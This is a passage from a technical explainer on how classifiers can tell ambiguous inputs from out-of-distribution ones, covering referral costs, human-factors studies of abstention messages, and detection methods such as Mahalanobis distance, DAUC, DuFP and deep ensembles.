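Suppose a photograph is of a kind ten times as common among OOD inputs as among ID inputs, and p is 0.98. For the same photograph and network output, the action with the lowest expected loss depends on how common OOD inputs are. If one input in a thousand is OOD, q is about 0.01 and the classifier should label the photograph. If one in a hundred is OOD, q is about 0.09 and the classifier should refer it. If one in ten is OOD, q is about 0.53 and the classifier should reject it.

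The other ratio is no easier to find, because the builder has no representative collection of the inputs that might turn up. An unfamiliarity score can't replace q either, because a score of 0.3 may only mean that the input's feature vector lies 0.3 units from that of the nearest cat.

The share of OOD inputs also changes once a system is in use. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis now operate in 15 US cities and keep encountering unexpected situations they have no script to handle. An estimate of the OOD share made in the first city may be wrong for cities added later.

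A builder can still try several plausible values for the share of inputs that are OOD and see whether the action changes. If a kind of photograph is a hundred times rarer among OOD inputs than among ID inputs, q stays near 0.001 even when one input in ten is OOD, so a confident label is safe across the whole range. For the earlier photograph, the action depends almost entirely on the OOD share, which the builder has to guess.

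### Two ways to say "I don't know"

A classifier can refuse to label an input because it cannot choose between two classes or because the input doesn't belong to any class it was trained on, and the message to the user should give the reason. For the blurred animal, the message could be "This is a cat or a dog, but the picture is too blurred to tell which. Please take another." For the screwdriver, it could be "This does not look like a cat or a dog, so there is no label." The screwdriver message should not include class names with percentages, since "cat, 97%" would mislead the user.

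LaRocco and colleagues surveyed clinicians about two cases that an AI prescriber had handed over. In one, several drugs were defensible and the evidence favoured none of them. In the other, the training data contained few patients like the one being treated. About 60% of the clinicians said the cases needed fundamentally different approaches, while 23% would have reviewed both in the same way.

In the first case, 71% of the clinicians wanted the screen to show a list of competing drugs, compared with 37% in the second. The share who wanted just the patient's data, with no recommendation, rose from 15% to 47%. Unlike an input that belongs to none of the classes, a rare patient may still need one of the usual drugs, which could be why so many clinicians still wanted the list in the second case. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and the survey recorded their preferences,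 which may differ from what would help them.

To test what helps, Bondi and colleagues showed each participant some photographs with no message, some with the model's guess, some with a note that the model had deferred to a person, and some with both the guess and the note. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% with the note alone. The researchers suspect that the note made people look more carefully. Showing the guess lowered accuracy on average, and when people saw a wrong guess without the note, they were right 42% of the time.

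The researchers had balanced the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them, which made its guesses useless. The result is still a reason not to show a reviewer the classifier's top label when there is almost no evidence for it over the alternatives. For the blurred animal, "cat or dog" is probably better than "cat, 55%".

Giving people a list of possible labels helps only if the list is short. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 people label ImageNet photographs with no help, one guess from a model, ten guesses, or a list that grew longer with the model's uncertainty. On difficult in-distribution photographs, people with the variable-length list were right 74% of the time when it was relatively short and 53% when it was long. When they chose a wrong label, the right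 one was on their list 60% of the time. A later section explains how to build such lists so that they contain the right class at a chosen rate.

Zhang and colleagues also distorted photographs with heavy blur, frost or snow. On the difficult ones with the longest lists, people were right 52% of the time without help, 51% when shown the list, 41% when shown one guess and 30% when shown ten. But on the difficult ones with shorter lists, the list raised accuracy from 24% to 45%. They call these photographs out-of-distribution, but each still showed one of the known classes, so a list could contain the right answer, which it never could for an object outside those classes, such as a screwdriver.

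Withholding a model's prediction can also mislead people. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once. A model scored each cause separately. One group of clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the model's wrong scores and a few correct ones.

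On those causes, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw the wrong scores and 55% when they saw the message. The difference between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. But the rate of missed treatments rose from 31% without AI to 42% with the message, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. The rate of unnecessary treatments hardly changed.

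Some clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though everyone in that group had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. A more explicit message, such as "not assessed, please check for pneumonia", might work better, but the study did not test one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians.

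A refusal can change how people treat later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser showed "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. Everyone then received sound advice on the last two decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, earlier refusals raised acceptance of that advice from 38% to 53%. Among the others, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

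None of these experiments gave people separate messages for ambiguous and out-of-distribution inputs and compared what they did next. The clinicians in the survey wanted separate messages, which make sense because the two kinds of input call for different actions, but the effect of such messages on decisions is still untested.

### Limits on referral

Referral saves a lot of work when it is rare. In the wildlife project, Bondi and colleagues chose a setting that sends 1% of photographs to people, or about 1,000 a month instead of 109,000. At ten seconds for a difficult photograph and one second for an easy one, this cuts the work from about 33 hours a month to about 3. The paper gives the starting figure as 302 hours, but that is based on ten seconds for every photograph.

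Referring doubtful inputs to a person can cause delays when many inputs become doubtful at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed some answers and added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that cars froze and caused traffic jams.

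The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* reports that Waymo has 70 remote staff for 3,000 cars. If 300 cars stopped at junctions ask for help at the same moment and each check takes 30 seconds, the last ones wait two and a half minutes for an answer.

A queue therefore raises the cost of referral. If waiting adds 4 to both referral costs in the table, they become 5 and 12. Referring then always costs more than rejecting, so the classifier should stop referring. When q is 0, it should give the label if p is above 0.6 and otherwise fall back to the safe state.

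Waymo's response went in both directions. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company told its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves, and planned an update to help them cross dark junctions "more decisively". The episode also shows that a stopped car is safe only if it is out of the way. A builder should choose a fallback that still works when hundreds of machines use it at once.

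### What each group is worth for training

The inputs that a classifier does not label can also be used in the next round of training, and new labels help most when those inputs are OOD. If a hundred foxes turn up among the rejected photographs, a person can label them and the builder can add a "fox" class. Boatas and colleagues suggest checking whether rejected readings form clusters, which may reveal a new class before anyone has named it.

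Labelling rejected inputs and training on them may help mainly with similar inputs. Labelled screwdrivers should help the classifier with other screwdrivers, but the keyboard-and-porcupine experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that they will help little with hamsters. Some rejected inputs should not be used for training at all. For example, if a reading looks strange because a sensor is broken, the sensor should be repaired and the reading left out of the training data.

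New labels help little with ambiguous inputs. Anyone labeling the blurred animal has to guess. Even correct labels, perhaps from a sharper picture taken a moment later, would mainly let the builder check whether about half of the photographs the classifier scores (0.5, 0.5) are cats.

Some photographs are clear to people but get ambiguous predictions from the classifier. A sharp picture of an unusual cat may get (0.5, 0.5) because the training set contained few cats like it, and a label for that picture is valuable. A simple test is to show each doubtful photograph to three people separately. The photograph is worth adding to the training set if they agree, but probably not if they disagree. When people agree but the errors persist after more training, the model may be too simple for the task. Hendrickx and colleagues note that more data will not fix this, and that a more flexible model needs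 more computation and often more data.

Counting the groups separately over time also helps. LaRocco and colleagues point out that a single total for uncertainty cannot distinguish a model that is getting worse from cases that are inherently hard. For the cat-and-dog classifier, more ambiguous photographs might mean a dirty lens, while more unknown ones might mean that people have started to photograph something new.

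The builder should have people label a random sample of all inputs, including those the classifier labelled confidently, because reviewers would otherwise never see its confident mistakes. Most labels for clear inputs will only confirm that the classifier was right, but the sample also gives an estimate of the share of OOD inputs. If 5 of 500 are OOD, the share is about 1%, with a plausible range from 0.3% to 2.3%. For the photograph whose kind is ten times as common among OOD inputs as among others, giving the label is still the best choice at the low end of that range and referral is best at the high end, but outright rejection is no longer the best choice anywhere in it.

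## Sorting inputs by where they fall in the network's features

Class probabilities are not enough to tell ambiguous inputs from OOD ones, but the feature vector also carries information about how far an input lies from the training data. The blurred animal should land where cats and dogs overlap, and the screwdriver should land away from both. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks*, Soni, Shah and Moore (2020) use this idea to sort inputs into "certain", "uncertain" and "outlier". For example, given a photograph that fits both "great white shark" and "scuba diver", the standard image network VGG19 gives one label a much higher probability than the other, while their method identifies the photograph as ambiguous.

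The decision rule as printed contains a mistake that would put many inputs in the wrong group. But most later methods use the same components, so the method is a good place to start.

### From class averages to three groups

The method works on a trained network. It passes every training example through the network once and records the activations, the numbers that the layers produce. Soni and colleagues collect both low-level and high-level activations, so the resulting list is much longer than an ordinary feature vector. For each class j and each feature k, the method stores the mean μ_jk and the variance σ²_jk.

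When a new input x arrives, the method takes the two classes that the network ranks highest and computes the distance to each:

d_j² = Σ_k (x_k − μ_jk)² / σ²_jk.

This is a simplified squared Mahalanobis distance. It measures each difference in standard deviations, so being 3 units from the average cat counts for a lot on a feature that barely varies among cats and for little on one that varies widely. The method then sorts the input in three steps:

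1. If the input lies outside the "joint" distribution of the top two classes, it is an outlier.
2. Otherwise, if the two distances are within k% of each other, it is uncertain between those classes.
3. Otherwise, it is certain.

Soni and colleagues choose k by experiment but do not give its value.

### The original Mahalanobis detector

Much of this comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They compute a mean μ_c for each class and a single covariance matrix Σ for all the classes, which records how each pair of features varies together. Their unfamiliarity score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

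min over c of (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).

The full matrix makes a difference when features are correlated. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1), measured from the class mean, both have a squared distance of 2 under the simplified formula. With the full matrix, the squared distance is about 1 for (1, 1) and 200 for (1, −1), because one feature is almost never high while the other is low.

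Lee and colleagues justify their model of the features by linking it to softmax. If each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud and all the clouds have the same covariance Σ, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The squared distance from a feature vector x to each class contains the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is the same for every class and so cancels when the class probabilities are computed. This term makes all the distances large for a remote input, so cancelling it removes the information that would identify the screwdriver as an outlier. A softmax layer does not imply Gaussian features, though, since it can also classify features that are nothing like Gaussian.

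In one test, Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used pictures of house numbers as OOD inputs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, softmax confidence detected 32% of the house numbers and the plain Mahalanobis distance detected 55%. The Mahalanobis detection rate rose to 92% when they first changed each image slightly to reduce its distance, and to 96% when they also combined distances from several layers. But they tuned these additions on examples of the house numbers. When they instead tuned them on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool the network, the method detected 76%.

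Soni and colleagues kept the class distances and the nudge, but replaced the full covariance matrix with a separate list of variances for each class because of the matrix's size. They use 13,614 activations per image from VGG16, a close relative of VGG19, so a full matrix would have about 185 million entries, compared with 13,614 variances per class in the simplified version.

This saving may discard useful information. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, took the 512 final features of a network trained on CIFAR-10 and rotated them into uncorrelated directions, ordered from most to least variable. A classifier that used only the top 9 directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. But those 503 directions were better for detecting house numbers,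 with an AUROC of 0.94, as good as the distance computed from all 512, compared with 0.88 for the top 9.

The directions that detect OOD inputs best therefore mostly differ from the ones that separate the classes. Each combines many features, so it cannot be identified from the variances of single features. The result also gives some reason to expect that separate scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity can work, because much of the information about the two lies in different directions.

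Kamoi and Kobayashi also found that they could ignore the classes and measure the distance from the overall mean almost as well. Combining that distance with ODIN, which uses the softmax output, improved detection. In one test on a kind of OOD image they had not used for tuning, the AUROC was 0.68 for ODIN, 0.74 for the distance and 0.86 for the two together.

### What the tests measured

Soni and colleagues directly compared their simplified detector with Lee's only once, and it did about as well at separating CIFAR-10 from TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs. But that comparison tested OOD detection, and their main claim is about separating uncertain inputs from outliers.

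They made "uncertain" images by altering confidently classified ones until the network just switched to another label, for instance from airplane to bird. Their method distinguished the altered images from normal ones better than softmax confidence did, though the paper shows only curves and gives no AUROCs.

These images are poor substitutes for ambiguous ones, because an altered airplane usually still looks like an airplane to a person. Lee and colleagues also found that the Mahalanobis distance picks out adversarial images as abnormal, with an AUROC of 0.96 for one type of attack, so in the network's features such images may be closer to OOD inputs than to ambiguous ones. Softmax confidence would easily catch an image right on the boundary between two classes, since the two classes should have nearly equal probabilities. It did poorly on these images, which suggests that many of them had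 gone well past the boundary.

Soni and colleagues generated 10,000 images of random noise as outliers, and their method flagged 86% of them. Random noise is an extreme case of OOD input, so 1,400 misses is not a strong result. They also do not report how many ordinary images the same rule flagged, so the 86% does not show how well the method separates noise from ordinary images.

Two more tests measured how confidence changes as an image gets worse. When they turned a handwritten 1 on its side, softmax confidence in "7" was 99%, while their method was very uncertain between 7 and 4. That is better than a confident mistake, but a sideways 1 is neither digit, so "outlier" might be a more useful answer. They then added black and white dots to test images. With 30% noise on CIFAR-10, their method scored 70.8 for keeping confidence in the right label, compared with 60.4 for softmax. They count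 this as robustness, but it is not obviously good for a three-way sorter, since an image that has lost much of its detail may have become ambiguous.

Soni and colleagues also say their method helps prevent adversarial attacks, but they never test it against an attacker who knows about it and tries to evade it. Kamoi and Kobayashi mention earlier work in which several detectors of adversarial images turned out to be fairly easy to bypass. None of the experiments mixes clear, ambiguous and out-of-distribution inputs and counts how many of each are sorted correctly.

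### The mistake in the outlier test

The outlier test checks whether an input lies outside the "joint" distribution of the top two classes. Soni and colleagues give this distribution a mean of μ₁ + μ₂ and a variance of σ₁² + σ₂². Those formulas describe the sum of two feature vectors, such as one from a randomly drawn cat photo and one from a randomly drawn dog photo. But a single photo has only one feature vector, and the test needs to determine whether that vector could have come from either class.

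Suppose a single feature has a mean of 4 for cats and 6 for dogs, with a variance of 1 for both. The sum of a cat's value and a dog's value then has mean 10 and variance 2. The point 5, halfway between the classes, is perfectly ambiguous, but its squared distance from the sum is (5 − 10)² / 2 = 12.5. The point 10 has a squared distance of 0, even though it is four standard deviations from the average dog and six from the average cat.

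Soni and colleagues use a cut-off of 1 + √2, or about 2.4, for one feature. According to their text, an input beyond the cut-off is an outlier, so the ambiguous point is an outlier and the remote one is not. Their printed inequality is reversed and labels an input an outlier when its distance is below the cut-off. The two mistakes happen to cancel in this example, so both points get the right label. But a point at −20 has a squared distance of 450, so the printed inequality fails to label it an outlier.

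The classification also depends on where zero is. If we subtract 5 from every value, cats average −1 and dogs average 1. The photographs are the same, but the sum now has mean 0, the ambiguous midpoint is also at 0, and the printed inequality classifies that midpoint as an outlier. It is hard to see how such a rule could match Lee's detector, so the program that Soni and colleagues ran may differ from the formulas they published.

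An equal mixture of the two classes better describes "a cat or a dog". Its mean is 5 and its variance is 2, of which 1 comes from the spread within each class and 1 from the gap between their means. The squared distance is now 0 for the midpoint and 12.5 for the point at 10. The values have swapped, and the rule in the text gives the right answer for both.

Treating the mixture as a single Gaussian still fails when the classes are far apart. If cats average 0 and dogs average 20, the mixture's mean is 10, so a point at 10 has a squared distance of 0 even though it is ten standard deviations from either class. The half-aged catalytic converter was an example of this. Lee's distance to the nearest class avoids the problem. In the first example, it gives 1 for the ambiguous midpoint and 16 for the point at 10. In this one, it gives 100 for the midpoint between the classes.

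### Comparing the two distances

The k% test can mislabel outliers as uncertain. With cats at 4 and dogs at 6, a point at 100 is 96 units from cats and 94 from dogs. These distances differ by about 2%, so the k% test would label the point uncertain if the outlier test missed it. Any remote input is roughly equidistant from all the classes, so the outlier test has to come first and be reliable.

With many features, even a clear input is almost equally far from different class means. Suppose a network has 13,614 independent features, each with variance 1, and the cat and dog means are 10 units apart, which separates the classes almost perfectly. A typical cat has a squared distance of about 13,614 from the cat mean, because each feature adds 1 on average, and about 13,714 from the dog mean. The distances themselves are 116.7 and 117.1, a difference of less than 0.4%. With only 10 features and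 the same gap between the means, they would be 3.2 and 10.5. A value of k that works for one network may therefore be useless for another.

The difference between the squared distances is a better guide. If the classes are equally common Gaussians with the same covariance, the odds in favour of cat are

exp((d_dog² − d_cat²) / 2).

Subtracting one distance from the other cancels the random variation they share. For the typical cat, the difference is 100 whether there are 10 features or 13,614, and the odds are e⁵⁰ to 1. For the ambiguous midpoint, the difference is 0 and the odds are even. These odds are another form of the softmax probabilities, so they don't indicate whether the input is remote.

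### Why the chi-squared cut-off fails

A builder also has to choose a cut-off for the distance. Soni and colleagues base theirs on the standard result that, if the N features are independent and Gaussian, the squared distance of a genuine class member follows a chi-squared distribution with mean N and variance 2N. For 13,614 features, the mean is 13,614 and the standard deviation is about 165. They set the cut-off one standard deviation above the mean, at about 13,779.

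Even if all the assumptions held, about 16% of genuine members would exceed that value. A stricter cut-off, at about 14,000, should bring false alarms down to 1%. But neighbouring activations in a network often respond to the same pattern, so the features are far from independent. As an extreme example, suppose they come in groups of 100 identical copies. The average squared distance is still 13,614, but with only about 136 independent quantities, random variation cancels out less and the standard deviation rises tenfold to about 1,650. The stricter cut-off would then flag about 39% of genuine members instead of 1%.

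The Gaussian assumption fails too. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) plotted the features of several ImageNet networks and found many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. The chi-squared formula doesn't account for these extreme values.

It is safer to set the cut-off from the measured distances of held-out ID inputs. If the cut-off is the tenth-largest distance among 1,000 held-out photographs, about 1% of similar photographs will exceed it, however correlated or irregular the features are. The photographs must be held out because the means and variances were computed from the training examples, whose distances therefore tend to be smaller. This method controls only the rate of false alarms, and no cut-off will detect screwdrivers whose features fall among those of cats.

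### Density and past mistakes

A mean and a variance describe a class poorly if its examples form several clusters, such as cats photographed indoors and outdoors. *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) instead compares an input with individual examples. Its method, DAUC, takes inputs that another measure has already marked as uncertain and sorts them by the likely cause of the uncertainty.

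DAUC starts with a kernel, a function that is large when two inputs have similar feature vectors and falls towards zero as they move apart. A common choice is K = exp(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the vectors. The density at x is the average of the kernel over all N training examples:

p(x) = (1/N) Σ_i K(x, x_i).

The unfamiliarity score is 1/p(x). DAUC marks an input as OOD if its density is lower than that of every training example. This cut-off depends on the oddest training example, so one stray photograph of a screwdriver in the training set could stop DAUC from flagging similar images. Each training example's density also includes the example itself, so it is inflated compared with a new input's. Setting the cut-off at a quantile of held-out examples' densities would avoid both problems.

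For the remaining inputs, DAUC uses a separate set of labelled validation examples and groups them by true class and predicted class. Let P(a→b) be the average kernel value between x and the examples of class a that the network labelled b. If the network labels x as ĉ, the two other scores are

boundary score = Σ P(c→c), over all classes c other than ĉ

mistake score = Σ P(c→ĉ), over all classes c other than ĉ.

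When the cat-and-dog classifier predicts "cat", the boundary score is high if the input resembles dogs that the classifier labelled correctly, and the mistake score is high if the input resembles dogs that the classifier mislabelled as cats. An input can score high on both.

The mistake score can flag some of the clear inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two crescent-shaped classes, each with a small extra cluster in the other's region. A linear classifier gets the extra clusters wrong, and shifting its boundary slightly would not help. Fixing these errors requires a different model or different features, while fine-tuning may be enough for inputs near the boundary. But the score can only flag mistakes like those in the validation set. If the network mislabels 1% of 1,000 dog photographs in that set as cats, the mistake score for "cat" depends on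 only ten photographs.

Sun and colleagues tested DAUC on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary handwritten digits with artificial ones that each resemble two digits, and used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. They measured F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of inputs flagged as part of a group that belong there with the share of the group that the method finds. They repeated the test on Dirty-CIFAR-10, a similar collection they built from photographs, with handwritten digits as the OOD inputs.

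| Group | F1 on Dirty-MNIST | F1 on Dirty-CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Near a boundary | 0.961 | 0.887 |
| Resembling past mistakes | 0.924 | 0.705 |

Sun and colleagues report results for all the groups, unlike Soni and colleagues, and their boundary scores are good. Their OOD scores are less impressive than they look, because clothing is very different from digits and two off-the-shelf outlier detectors also scored 1.000 on Dirty-MNIST after rounding. The weakest figure is 0.705, for past mistakes on Dirty-CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues tested the mistake score for Dirty-MNIST on a set in which half of the inputs were misclassified. If they did the same for Dirty-CIFAR-10, flagging every input would have given an F1 of 0.667, so the score added little.

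DAUC can also show which kinds of input other uncertainty measures detect. On Dirty-MNIST, almost all of the 5% of inputs with the highest uncertainty under an ensemble were OOD. Averaging randomised passes through a single network did much worse, and gave some of the clothing images among the lowest uncertainty scores.

The boundary score measures how close an input is to other classes but not how close it is to its own, a weakness that matters for near OOD. Suppose the typical cat and the typical dog are 2 units apart. A photograph that lands exactly on the typical cat has a kernel value of exp(−2), or 0.14, with the typical dog. A fox 3 units from both has a value of exp(−4.5), or 0.01, with each. The cat therefore gets a boundary score twelve times as high as the fox, although the fox fits the two classes equally well.

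Kernel densities also work poorly when there are many features, because almost every example is far from every other. Sun and colleagues used networks with small final layers and reported that about 10 features were enough in all their experiments, including those on CIFAR-10, but many standard image networks have hundreds or thousands. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which the next section covers, also uses density but changes how the network learns its features.

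### The length of the feature vector

All these methods depend on the network's features, so the same distance can work well on one network and badly on another. Müller and Hein compared two networks on NINCO, a set of OOD images that its makers checked to exclude ImageNet classes. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, the Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 31% of the OOD images on one network and 58% on the other. The network with the worse result was the more accurate classifier, at 87.1% against 84.5%.

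Müller and Hein trace much of the difference to the length of the feature vectors, which on some networks varies far more than the Gaussian model allows. Suppose two images have feature vectors of length 10 and 50, and each differs from its class average by 20% of its length. The differences are then 2 and 10. With a common standard deviation of 5, these are 0.4 and 2 standard deviations, so the squared distances are 0.16 and 4. Images with short feature vectors therefore look familiar to the detector whatever they show. Black or single-colour images produce little activity in the network, so their vectors are short, which explains why the detector sometimes accepts them.

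Mahalanobis++ addresses this by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. Across 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD collections, this reduced the average share of OOD images accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for softmax confidence. On the more accurate network in the NINCO comparison, the share fell from 58% to 31%. That network had also failed 10 of 17 tests with simple synthetic images, meaning it accepted at least 10% of the images in each, but it passed all 17 after the change.

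Normalising the features also spread the false alarms more evenly. On that network, the original detector rejected ID images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and the detector with normalised features rejected ID images from 728. A detector that keeps rejecting the same few kinds of ordinary image can be a serious problem even if its overall false-alarm rate is low.

Normalising slightly worsened results on 3 of the 44 networks, including two whose feature lengths already varied little. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) offers a compromise that adjusts the lengths by an amount the builder can choose from ID data alone. It did better than a fixed normalisation in most settings. The change takes only a line of code, so a builder can try both versions. But even with Mahalanobis++, the average network accepts about a third of the OOD images, and a three-way sorter that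 uses the same distance will treat those as clear or ambiguous.

### Features from pretrained models

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) fits a single Gaussian to the features of a pretrained network without fine-tuning it, much like the class-free distance of Kamoi and Kobayashi. It adds a small constant to every variance so that the covariance matrix always has an inverse. Without this, 500 photographs with 1,000 features each would leave many directions with no variation, and the formula would divide by zero. The method avoids the expense of labelling, but because its distance ignores the classes, it can only measure how unfamiliar an input is.

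Vision-language models learn from pictures and their captions. The best-known one, CLIP, turns both images and text into feature vectors, and classifies a photograph by checking whether its vector is closer to that of "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a dog". *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) fits a Gaussian to the image features of each class and combines the result with the usual softmax confidence. This raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers from 0.84 to 0.88 on ImageNet and from 0.76 to 0.98 on satellite images.

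CLIP's features are strongly correlated, so Lin and colleagues first reduced them to the 128 uncorrelated directions along which they vary most. This raised the AUROC of the Gaussian part from 0.82 to 0.88 on ImageNet and from 0.85 to 0.93 on pictures of food, but lowered it slightly on textures. Soni and colleagues kept only the variances, which does much less harm when the features are rotated in this way. With fewer than 400 images per class, variances alone worked better than a full covariance matrix, which has too many entries to estimate from so little data.

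Kamoi and Kobayashi found that the least variable directions are the best for OOD detection, which seems to conflict with this result, but the tasks are different. Lin and colleagues were looking for wrong answers on known classes, where the directions that separate the classes matter most. A builder who wants separate scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity could compute the first from the most variable directions and the second from all of them. This would need testing, because the two studies used different networks.

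Lin and colleagues observe that their method mainly catches ambiguous or noisy images. This is partly because their formula converts the densities under the different classes into shares that add up to one, which discards the overall distance, as softmax does. The method also did badly on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually hard natural photographs of known classes, where its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.76 for plain softmax confidence.

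Builders often adapt CLIP to their own classes, which can make it overconfident on OOD inputs that share a superficial trait with a known class. In *Beyond Raw Similarity*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) keep a frozen copy of the model alongside the adapted one. For each class, they compare both models' image features with both models' text features and add up the four similarities. An OOD image that closely matches a class in the adapted model must then also match it in the frozen model to get a high score. They report better OOD detection than strong CLIP-based methods.

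The paper also proves that the total cannot exceed 4 cos(δ/2), where δ is the larger of the two angles between frozen and adapted features. This bound guarantees little when δ is small. It is 3.94 out of a possible 4 at 20 degrees, and 3.46 at 60 degrees. The method produces a single OOD score, so identifying ambiguous inputs would still require a separate score.

### Two scores from the nearest neighbours

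*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes both scores from the same features. Its method, DuFP, divides each feature vector by its length, as Mahalanobis++ does, and then measures r_c, the distance from the input to its k-th nearest training example in class c. The value of k is proportional to class size, so that the distances are comparable. The density of class c at the input is proportional to 1/r_c^d, where d is the number of features.

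The atypicality score is 1 divided by the density of the predicted class, so it rises with r for that class. The ambiguity score is the probability of the strongest competing class divided by the probability of the predicted class. If the classes are equally common, it is simply

(r_predicted / r_competitor)^d.

The table shows some invented distances for d = 2, with the atypicality scores scaled so that the sharp cat gets 1.

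| Photograph and label | r for cats | r for dogs | Ambiguity | Atypicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat, "cat" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Blurred animal, "cat" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Screwdriver, "cat" | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.64 | 100 |
| Sharp cat, "dog" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 16 | 16 |

The ratio compares the competing class with the predicted one, so it avoids the weakness of DAUC's boundary score. The blurred animal and the screwdriver have fairly similar ambiguity scores but very different atypicality scores, as a three-way split requires.

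The last row shows a familiar cat that the network has mislabelled. Its ambiguity score is far above 1, which correctly suggests that the label is wrong. Its atypicality score is also high, but only because the formula compares the photograph with dogs. The smallest r over all the classes, which is 0.1 here, would be a better measure of unfamiliarity.

The ambiguity score is also unreliable as a literal ratio of probabilities when there are many features. With 512 features, a competing class that is 1% farther away than the predicted one gets a ratio of 1/1.01⁵¹², or about 0.006, implying odds of about 163 to 1. Correlated features carry far too little information to justify those odds. If the classes are equally common, the score still ranks inputs correctly, so a builder can set its threshold from held-out data.

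DuFP ranks unlabelled test inputs so that people can check them in an order that finds a network's mistakes early, but it does not sort them into groups. To produce the ranking, it takes the logarithm of each score, rescales both to run from 0 to 1 over the whole test set, and combines them in a weighted average. The rescaling makes each result depend on the other inputs in the set, so it would not suit a classifier that handles one photograph at a time.

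Li, Chen and colleagues tested DuFP on four image and two text datasets, each in its original form, with natural corruptions and with adversarial changes. Compared with 22 other methods, DuFP was best at ranking mistakes in 14 of the 18 settings and second best in the other 4. All the inputs came from known classes, so the tests do not show how well the atypicality score would detect an input from an unknown class, such as the screwdriver. Sorting inputs into clear, ambiguous and out-of-distribution would also require skipping the final averaging, which can again give the blurred animal and the screwdriver the same score.

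## Computing one score for ambiguity and another for unfamiliarity

DuFP computes both scores from distances between feature vectors, while an ensemble compares the predictions of several networks. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty measures ambiguity from the softmax output and unfamiliarity from the features. An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need, and each can fail to flag an unfamiliar input, such as a screwdriver, for a different reason.

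### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

A deep ensemble usually has three to ten networks. They start from different random weights and train on the same examples in different orders, so they learn slightly different decision boundaries. Their predictions should match on inputs similar to the training data and may differ on others.

*JUCAL* compares the members to doctors. Several doctors may all be too unsure to make a diagnosis, or they may make confident diagnoses that contradict each other. Averaging their opinions can give the same result in both cases. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, helps to tell them apart:

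H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k.

With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. With two classes it is highest at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If M members make predictions p_1 to p_M and the average prediction is p̄, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + disagreement.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The members' mean entropy is the ambiguity score, and their disagreement is the unfamiliarity score. The disagreement is called mutual information because it measures how much we would learn from the true label about which member to trust. The table shows invented predictions from two members.

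| Photograph | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Mean entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Blurred animal | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Screwdriver | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5) for both the blurred animal and the screwdriver, so their total uncertainty is the same, but the separate scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity can tell them apart.

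Each ensemble member gives the screwdriver the same entropy as the sharp cat. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this. If two inputs have the same total uncertainty but the members disagree more about one of them, at least one member must give that input lower entropy than the other. Someone who trains only one network cannot know whether it is such a member.

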